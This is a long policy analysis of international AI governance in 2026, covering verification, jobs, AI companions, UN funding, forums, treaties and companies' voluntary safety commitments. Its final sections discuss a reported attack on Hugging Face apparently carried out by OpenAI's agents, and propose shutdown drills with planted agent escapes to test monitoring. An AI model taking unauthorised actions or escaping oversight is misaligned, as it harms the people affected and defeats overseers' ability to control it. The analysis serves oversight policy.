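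Inspection could also expose trade secrets and military information. If companies hesitate to show their secrets even to evaluators they have invited, governments will hesitate much more to show theirs to a rival's inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined and that reveal only whether a rule was kept. Nobody has yet tested such devices against a state determined to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors have no reason to enter the military sites. Governments can do this now, but it gets harder with every site they build for both uses.

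### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration opposes slowing AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported. He added that "we have to be careful". The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, so the administration accepts some outside scrutiny if it isn't legally required. In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, but this is not government policy.

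China's government speaks of balancing development and safety. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations and argues that export controls and technological blockades make countries less willing to cooperate. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This criticism is not a formal reply, but it has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to restrict the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy.

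Both governments say that people should stay in control of AI, and they have announced a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has offered to slow its own developers, but they could still work together on the power meters and network devices that any limit on AI development would need. Neither would have to slow its developers while engineers tested whether the equipment worked.

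## Responding to effects on jobs, autonomy and inequality between countries

AI's effects on jobs and on people's judgement build up over years, without a single event that would prompt officials to act. This is one reason why the Report's systemic risks get less international attention than cyberattacks or weapons. For example, the United States and China have announced a channel for serious AI incidents, but it would not be used to report that young graduates are getting fewer job interviews.

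When an employer hires fewer people, the cause may be AI, high interest rates or weak demand, and it is often all three. Bengio and colleagues add that job losses and productivity gains often come from the same uses of AI. A government can ban an app that undresses people in photographs, but banning software that replaces translators would also deprive everyone else of cheaper translations.

Governments set their own taxes, unemployment benefits and school curricula, and voters expect them to. Common rules would leave less room for experiments, which are particularly useful here because studies of retraining, the usual proposal for displaced workers, have had mixed results.

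### What crosses borders

Some of these effects do reach other countries. Poorer countries have used outsourced work to develop, and its loss could make that harder. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed customer service, copywriting and gig work among the outsourced jobs at risk.

When AI replaces jobs, governments can also lose the tax revenue from them. As an invented example, suppose a call centre in a poorer country employs 1,000 people at $6,000 a year, and the government collects 15% of their wages, or $900,000 a year. If the centre's foreign client switches to an AI service, its money goes to a developer in another country, whose government taxes the profits. The poorer country's government then has 1,000 people to retrain and $900,000 less a year to spend. Bengio and colleagues expect that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of companies, many of whom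 live abroad.

Small states also have little influence over the design of AI products that companies sell worldwide. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI systems to be sold only with a right to cut them off in an emergency. A company could stop selling in Barbados, but refusing 20 small states that asked for the same terms would be harder.

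The last cross-border issue is unequal access to AI. More than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with less than 10% in many lower-income economies. The International AI Safety Report cites one study's estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

### Evidence on jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

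The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed jobs and grew by 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there are now about 89 in the first and 110 in the second. The 19% is how much smaller 89 is than 110, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had.

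The gap is widening. Exame's *Estudo de Stanford revela como a inteligência artificial afeta empregos* (2026) reports a gap of 15% in July 2025. The Indian Express reports 13% for the previous year, probably because the first version of the study used less data.

AI may not be the whole explanation. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap emerged before generative AI, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

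The results are compatible with the Danish and American studies that found no effect on overall employment, because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. A British study also found slower hiring at highly exposed firms, particularly for junior positions. A finance minister who watches only the unemployment rate could miss these effects for years.

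There is much less evidence from poorer countries. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could text. On average it made no clear difference, but businesses that had been doing well improved, while those that had been struggling did worse. The experiment didn't measure employment, but it suggests that AI could widen gaps within a poor country as well as between countries.

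### What the ILO, OECD and IMF can do

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can all work on AI without a new treaty. The ILO brings together governments, employers and unions, and its statisticians set the standards for counting jobs. The OECD compares its members' policies, and the IMF reviews the economy of almost every country, usually once a year.

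Governments could start by agreeing on how to define a job's exposure to AI. The IMF estimates that AI could affect around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, whereas an ILO index published in 2025 put the exposed share in high-income countries at about 34%. The two groups of countries are not identical, but most of the difference probably comes from how each organisation defines exposure. A labour minister with both figures can't tell how many workers to prepare for.

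The organisations could then track a few early indicators in the same way everywhere, such as hiring of young people in exposed occupations and activity in online freelance markets, which react quickly and cross borders. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, while another study found that demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Payroll records work less well where many people have informal jobs, so the ILO would also need to help poorer countries add questions on AI to their household surveys.

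With comparable figures, the OECD could assess which retraining schemes get people into work. The IMF could warn a government whose exports or tax revenue depend heavily on call centres. Governments may ignore this advice, but advice is more suitable than common rules when nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.

### Dependence, judgement and AI companions

On autonomy, Bengio and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI to think for them may get worse at thinking, like the doctors who became worse at spotting tumours unaided. A study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. However, the participants assessed themselves, and people who already think less critically may use AI more.

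Evidence on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, is stronger because it includes experiments. In one experiment, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct AI's mistakes when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Employers can test for this bias with "reliance drills", which check whether staff notice errors.

AI companions are chatbots that offer emotional relationships, often as a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users. Some studies have linked heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, which may be partly because lonely people seek out companions. Other studies found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for using companions were enjoyment and curiosity.

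OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its 700 million weekly users, or roughly a million people. It found signs of an acute crisis, such as psychosis or mania, in about 0.07%, or roughly 490,000 people. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, and Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. Specialist chatbots have brought small to moderate improvements in depression, so a ban on emotional chatbots could harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

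Governments have begun to regulate AI companions. China's draft rules of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, obtain a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. China's final rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, but they changed products before anyone had enforced them. Shortly before that date, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents.

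California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has similar measures. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

### Children as a first agreement

China and California reached this common ground without negotiating, so protecting children might be a realistic subject for a first agreement on autonomy. In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. Under the pledge, companies would have to prove that their systems were safe before letting children use them. Guterres compared this to how governments treat medicines and toys.

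The comparison is only partly convincing. Regulators know roughly what a medicine trial has to measure, but researchers have no agreed test for whether two years of conversation with a chatbot will harm a ten-year-old. Requiring real proof would keep companies from offering chatbots to children for years, while accepting a short test would fall short of what was pledged.

Companies would also have to know which users are children. Checking everyone's identity documents or faces creates records that a government could use to identify adults. Governments disagree about what harms children, and some would include information about homosexuality or political protest. The disagreement extends even to child sexual abuse material and grooming, which Qatar's reservations to the UN cybercrime treaty cover.

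A narrower agreement could avoid most of these problems. Governments could require companies to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, to direct suicidal users to human help, and to give independent researchers data on how children use their products. Providing data may be the most valuable of these duties because long-term studies are scarce, and several countries could jointly follow groups of children. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it is doubtful that it would sign this agreement. But companies that already build these features for California could offer them elsewhere at little extra cost.

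Such an agreement would not help adults who rely too much on AI at work. Employers, professional bodies and schools can address this problem more easily than diplomats can.

### The AI R&D divide

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls the unequal distribution of AI research and development between regions the "AI R&D divide". The 2026 edition no longer uses this heading, but the divide remains. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models and China 24.2%. Guterres said the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%.

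Cost is the main cause of the gap between countries in AI development. In late 2024 a leading AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and a developer needed thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Ten thousand chips would therefore cost $200 million to $300 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. Researchers also tend to move to countries that already have an AI industry. Workers in poorer countries do much of the "ghost work", such as labelling data and removing violent images. This work provides income, but often under precarious contracts, and some workers develop post-traumatic stress from what they see.

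The 2025 edition concluded that attempts to close the divide had not succeeded. It found no evidence that training programmes lead countries to produce significant models. It also said it was unclear whether new data centres would attract experts or stand idle without them.

Most countries may not need a frontier model of their own. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a November 2026 paper by the UN's scientific panel, AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The panel also found that countries can use test questions written by native speakers to check how well AI systems work in their languages. Such testing is much cheaper than training a model.

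### The UN's network and fund

The UN has two plans for helping countries that lack such skills. The first is a network of AI centres. Institutions from Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and other countries founded it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after almost two years of preparation. They plan to develop courses and promote open computing and data, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). By November the network had 27 centres in five regions, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported.

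Several countries want credit for the network. Fudan, whose centre helped to draft the network's rules, says that Chinese, Senegalese and Indian institutions led the preparations. *إشادة دولية بدور السعودية في تطوير الشبكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, traces the network to cooperation between Saudi Arabia and Kenya. This competition may bring in money and staff, but it could also lead sponsors to prefer visible courses to the slow work of maintaining tests and equipment.

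The second plan is a global fund that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). Guterres set a target of $3 billion for it in February 2026. Berliner Zeitung reported that in November the target was still around $3 billion in first pledges, and that the closing declaration of the summit in Barbados named no donors.

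Even if donors paid in full, dividing the money equally among 100 countries would give each $30 million, which would buy only 1,000 to 1,500 leading chips at 2024 prices and nothing else. Ten regional pools could each buy ten times as many, and their members could share the cost of running the chips. Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of this kind, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the members of a pool would have to agree on whose work runs first, and the host country could cut off the others' access.

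McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN relies on private companies for much of the computing power and expertise. Poorer countries could then become more dependent on the firms whose dominance worries the UN. This danger is real, but refusing the companies' help would leave many countries with very little. The fund could reduce this dependence by paying only for systems whose data and software a country can move to another supplier.

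### Is exclusion a safety risk?

Many developing countries regard exclusion from AI as one of its main risks. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Their governments may worry less about a distant loss of control over AI than about falling further behind, or about buying systems that work badly in their languages under rules that others wrote.

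The opposite worry is that "safety" could come to include every complaint about AI. If talks on screening DNA orders also had to settle who pays for data centres, a dispute over money could delay a measure that almost everyone supports. A government could also buy chips for its own companies and call it safety work.

To decide whether a project counts as safety, officials could ask whether it helps a country test AI systems, notice incidents or respond to them. Swahili test questions and a staffed incident office would count, because other countries also depend on them. A data centre for start-ups belongs in a development budget, though it may be an excellent investment.

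Governments can negotiate issues together even if they fund them separately. The Montreal Protocol had a fund that paid poorer countries' costs of replacing ozone-damaging chemicals, which gave them a reason to join. Rich countries that want incident reports from every country will probably have to offer something similar, and a fund will need donors before it can serve as an incentive.

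## Choosing a forum, a legal form and a way to check compliance

Governments need a forum for negotiating a fund, a format for incident reports or a standard for screening DNA orders, and they already have more AI forums than most of them can staff. They also have to decide whether to make what they agree binding and how to check compliance.

### Four tests for a forum

A forum should include those who control the risk. For frontier models, these are a few companies and the governments with legal power over them, above all those of the United States and China. Other countries can still make useful agreements without them, such as on how to test products already on sale, but they can't restrain the models' development.

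The forum must also be able to protect any secrets the task involves. People who discuss an unrepaired software flaw, for example, need secure channels and some reason to trust each other. The forum must be able to issue an incident warning within hours, but can perhaps take a year to agree on a testing standard. Finally, those affected have to accept the forum. A government that had no say in a rule has less reason to enforce it, and when every country's protection depends on the country that does the least, weak enforcement in one harms the others too.

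The table applies these tests to the main forums. The ratings are judgements.

| Forum | Includes those who control the risk | Handles secrets | Acts fast | Accepted by those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi | Yes: the United States, China and leading developers attend | No | About once a year | Widely |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Partly: both powers are UN members, but the United States opposes a UN role | No | The panel within months; the Dialogue once a year | Most widely |
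| G7 | The United States but not China | Fairly well | Yes, if its leaders agree | Poorly outside rich countries |
| G20 | Both governments | Poorly, because rivals belong to it | Slowly, by consensus | Better than the G7, though most small countries are absent |
| OECD | The United States but not China | Company reports, but not state secrets | Within a year or two | Mainly by its members |
| Council of Europe convention | The United States signed in 2024; China has not | Not designed for it | No | Mainly by democracies |
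| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | China but not the United States | Too new to judge | Too new to judge | By its 29 founding countries |
| Small coalitions | Only if they have the right members | Best | Best | Least |

No forum passes all four tests, partly because the tests conflict. Adding members makes a forum more acceptable but its secrets harder to keep. Wide membership also tends to weaken what members agree on, as the New Delhi summit of February 2026 illustrates. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration on 21 February. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. The declaration contains no concrete commitments.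 A draft of 13 February, which Table.Media (2026) published, described its guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding", so governments knew before the summit that signing would not bind them.

The UN's Global Dialogue has the same difficulty. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 100 countries and some 2,200 participants, according to the Global Network Initiative. Governments can say what they want at a meeting of that size, but they can't draft a test there. The UN's scientific panel moves faster. It published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about ten weeks after the attack, which is quick for a scientific review but much too slow for a warning.

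The G7 is a small group of allies, but a different country chairs it each year and sets new priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention the process. The OECD has permanent staff, so it can keep collecting companies' reports whoever chairs the G7. Governments that want a task done every year should give it to an organisation with permanent staff.

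The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. Parties to the Convention must ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and offer remedies to people it harms. These duties apply to public authorities. For private companies, each government may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The Convention does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

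The Convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Governments then report to each other, but face no penalties. The Convention could help someone if a ministry's software wrongly refuses them a benefit. It would do little about a rogue AI agent, because its duties are too general to specify when a developer should stop a model.

### Three appeals in nine weeks

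In autumn 2026, governments made three attempts to go further. Finland and Norway made the first on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

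The signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Mesazhi lists the United States, China, India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France among those that had not joined at the launch. The governments with legal power over most frontier developers were therefore missing. The call is not binding and doesn't specify thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments could therefore support it without agreeing on what would trigger a meeting.

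The second attempt was the Paris Call of 9 November, which President Emmanuel Macron organised. Companies and governments signed the same text, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states that signed that day were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color, but the United States did not sign.

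The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

Some of these promises are stronger than others. Developers "commit" to having a way to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring for new capabilities. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that allows no outside evaluation today could argue that it already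 complies. The signatories promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The Call's main achievement may be that two leading American developers made promises to foreign governments that their own government hasn't made.

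The third attempt was the summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text there. In his speech to the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", Arab News reported. Speaking to the press at the end, he called on them to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to RTTNews and dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). The second request is weaker, because a government could meet it by attending one meeting.

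Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI* that he wants the framework to include common terms, comparable evaluations, and shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses. Each country would also get guidance on the capacity it needs to test AI, and safeguards would be independently verifiable. Head Topics reported that Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres likewise wants compatible national approaches instead of a single model.

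A year is short for this. Gill named three meetings in 2027 that could advance the work: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Only the first two take place before Guterres's year ends in November. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also noted that the UN's talks on autonomous weapons had just been extended to 2028.

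The number of supporters depends on the date and on whether the source counts leaders or states:

| Text | Date | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Just before the Bridgetown summit | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 9 states and 9 companies |
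| Paris Call | Just before the Bridgetown summit | 17 states and 10 AI developers |
| Paris Call | 23 November, according to Macron | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |

Some newspapers wrongly reported that 22 countries had signed in September, partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The last two rows may not show growth either, because one counts states and developers and the other counts people.

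### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI in principle. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation would deter innovation and risk-taking, and the United States declined to sign the declaration, as DW (2025) reported. That September, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's 40 members, while 117 voted in favour.

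This position has serious arguments behind it. Most leading developers are American, so Washington can regulate them without other countries' permission and can change a rule when the technology changes. A world body might slow these companies while a rival ignored it. It would also give votes to governments that censor their citizens, and the talks on the UN cybercrime treaty showed how some of them would use those votes. But American law does not reach a Chinese open-weight model, and the administration has accepted this in practice by agreeing to an incident channel with China.

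China prefers the UN. The World Internet Conference argues that AI affects every country and that it is hard to constrain effectively with rules made by single countries or regions. The UN is also the only forum that includes nearly every country, including those that earlier AI initiatives left out, most of which are in the Global South. These countries would find a UN rule easier to accept than one from the G7.

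This position also serves China's interests. Many UN members are its partners, and it can raise American export controls at the UN. The UN also can't inspect a Chinese laboratory without China's consent. China did not join the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, even though the call asks UN members to consider the kind of institution a supporter of the UN might want. It may have objected to the part about verification, or it may have been waiting for Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump three days later. China has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai, so it does not support the UN exclusively.

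The United States cooperates more than its statements suggest. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, sent its treasury secretary to the Paris meeting, planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and still belongs to the Network. Organisers who want American expertise would probably do better to ask for technical work than for a signature.

### One central body or several

Many proposals for a central body take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told POLITICO he would personally prefer something similar within the UN but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because their approach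 is more focused.

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but comprehensive inspections became compulsory for many countries only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty requires them only of members without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to inspect the two most powerful countries, the United States and China, because they have the most advanced models. The Agency's record is therefore good evidence that international inspectors can do technical work, but weak evidence that these two countries would let them in.

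Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, described an alternative called a regime complex, a set of loosely connected institutions that deal with parts of the same problem, with none of them in charge. In climate policy, these include the UN's climate treaty, the Montreal Protocol, development banks and many smaller clubs. Keohane and Victor argued that governments' interests differed too much for a comprehensive system to be feasible, and that a regime complex could adapt better, since a failure in one place need not stop work elsewhere. They didn't consider every regime complex good, and proposed judging each by whether its parts fit together, who can hold it to account, how clear its rules are, how long it can last, how sound its knowledge is and how fair it is.

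AI already has such a complex, but it does badly on the first of these criteria. The same intrusion can fall under several incompatible labels, and a developer may have to report it to the EU, California and New York by different deadlines.

*Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers whether a central body should govern AI, drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security institutions. A central body would have more political power, and it would save governments the cost of attending many meetings, which matters most to poor countries. It could also hinder forum shopping, the practice of taking a proposal to whichever body is likely to approve it. However, a central body can be slow and brittle, and strict rules tend to keep countries from joining. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that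 locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. Because the paper relies on historical comparisons, it can identify what might go wrong but not how likely it is.

For the next year or two, several forums seem better than one central forum, mainly because the United States would stay out of a central one. They would work better if each had a specific task. The OECD could maintain the format for incident reports, the Network could develop tests, and the UN's scientific panel could review the evidence and bring in countries that belong to neither. The United States and China could use their own channel for alerts. If every forum adopted the same few definitions, a later central body could take over their work without starting again.

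Governments may mistake activity in many forums for progress. According to Gill, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with close to 50 the year before. None of the autumn's three appeals has yet produced a binding duty. Governments could give the separate forums a deadline, such as the end of 2027, to have a working incident system, and reconsider a central body if the forums miss it.

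### What makes a treaty work

A forum can produce several kinds of agreement:

| Form | How it starts | What happens if someone breaks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Leaders or companies sign, usually with immediate effect | Embarrassment | Signatories can stop complying at any time |
| Treaty | Governments sign and then ratify, often after a vote in parliament | A breach of international law, with penalties only if the treaty has them | Slow, and the states most likely to break it can stay out |
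| Framework convention with protocols | A general treaty first, with detailed rules later | The same, but only for states that accept the detailed rules | The details may never follow |
| Condition for market access | Each country passes a law | A company loses sales | Weak if few or small markets take part |

Binding agreements often fail to achieve their aims. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Of the design choices that negotiators control, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in those other fields more effective.

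These results have limits. Countries choose which treaties to join, so comparing members with non-members may attribute to a treaty improvements that its members would have made anyway. The comparison can also understate a treaty's effect if the treaty changes what every country considers normal, because non-members then improve too. The finding on enforcement comes from comparing treaties that also differ in subject and membership, so it suggests but does not prove that adding penalties would have made the weak ones work. Individual treaties can also do better than the average, as the Montreal Protocol did.

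Still, the review is a good reason not to spend ten years on an AI treaty with no enforcement. It also makes Macron's suggestion at Bridgetown more interesting than the Paris Call itself. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles. This would tie a safety rule to trade, the field where treaties have worked best, and give developers a commercial reason to comply.

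However, a country that shuts out a developer also deprives its own hospitals and companies of the developer's products. France, Finland and the Netherlands would have to act through the EU, which makes product rules for the whole single market. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A condition that covers only public purchases would cause fewer of these problems. Governments already choose their suppliers, and they can require an independent evaluation more easily by contract than by law.

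### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and labelling, and other companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

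A zero means that a company published nothing that earned a point. The company may still have protected its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Some of the 16 companies also had no frontier models, so certain commitments hardly applied to them. Because the study has no scores from before July 2023, it can't separate the effects of the commitments from what companies were already doing. It is much better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how often companies broke their commitments.

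At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Three developers had such a framework before the summit, and 12 had one by late 2025. The promise probably contributed to the increase, because it had a deadline and anybody could check whether a company had published its framework. New laws in Europe and California also gave companies reasons to write one.

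*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the 12 documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and by that standard they are weak. The companies scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria. A company that copied the best existing practice from all the others would score 52%. Most frameworks did not specify a numerical limit for tolerable risk or the capabilities that would lead the company to pause development.

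These scores, too, rate what the frameworks say rather than what companies do, and a company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a precise one. A young industry would also probably score badly on any list of criteria that older industries took decades to develop. But if a framework has no threshold for pausing, nobody can later prove that the company failed to pause.

Together, the two studies suggest that companies keep voluntary promises more reliably when the promises are specific and visible. This is a reason to write such promises now, whether or not governments agree on treaties. The studies don't show that companies will keep promises when doing so is expensive, because publishing a document costs a developer far less than delaying a product.

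### Measuring one promise from Paris

Signing a commitment, changing what a company does and reducing risk are separate achievements, and each needs different evidence. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call is a useful example because it is one of the firmest.

| What to establish | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company has promised | Its signature and a published procedure that names who can order a shutdown | The procedure may describe what the company already did |
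| The company has changed its practice | Unannounced drills that measure how many training and test runs staff can stop, and how long it takes | Staff may stop a drill quickly but hesitate to stop a run worth millions |
| The risk has fallen | The time from a model's first unauthorised action to the shutdown, and the damage in between | Serious incidents are rare, and better monitoring finds more of them |

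A company can change its practice without reducing the risk, which is the difference between the last two rows. Suppose a company keeps a promise to cut the time between an order and the shutdown from one hour to five minutes. Its practice has changed, but a faster shutdown would have made no difference to the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't conclude that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. To reduce that risk, a developer also has to notice an attack sooner, which the promise doesn't cover.

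Counting real incidents will not quickly show whether the promise has reduced the risk. If a developer has four serious incidents in the year before the promise and two in the year after, it cannot conclude that it has halved the risk. Even if the risk had not changed, chance alone would put two or fewer of the six incidents in the second year about 34% of the time. The count could also rise because the developer has started looking harder for incidents.

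Planted incidents would give a clearer answer. Embedded evaluators could secretly make agents attempt harmless escapes inside a controlled network and record how many the staff stop within an hour. In a hypothetical example, the staff stop 8 of 20 attempts before the company changes its monitoring and 17 of 20 a year later. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The result would depend on whether the planted escapes resemble real ones, so the evaluators should keep changing them.

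Governments would also need to compare developers that signed the Paris Call with those that didn't before crediting it with the improvement. Signatories might go from stopping 40% of planted escapes to 85%, while non-signatories go from 35% to 75%. Both groups would have improved a great deal, perhaps because the July attack frightened everybody, and signing would account for only about five of the signatories' 45 percentage points. Even those five could arise because more careful companies are more willing to sign.

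Companies outside the Call may refuse such drills, which would leave governments without the comparison. Governments could still publish the signatories' results in the Call's planned repository without revealing how the escapes worked. If they later set conditions for access to their markets or public contracts, they could require a minimum result in the drills as well as a signature.
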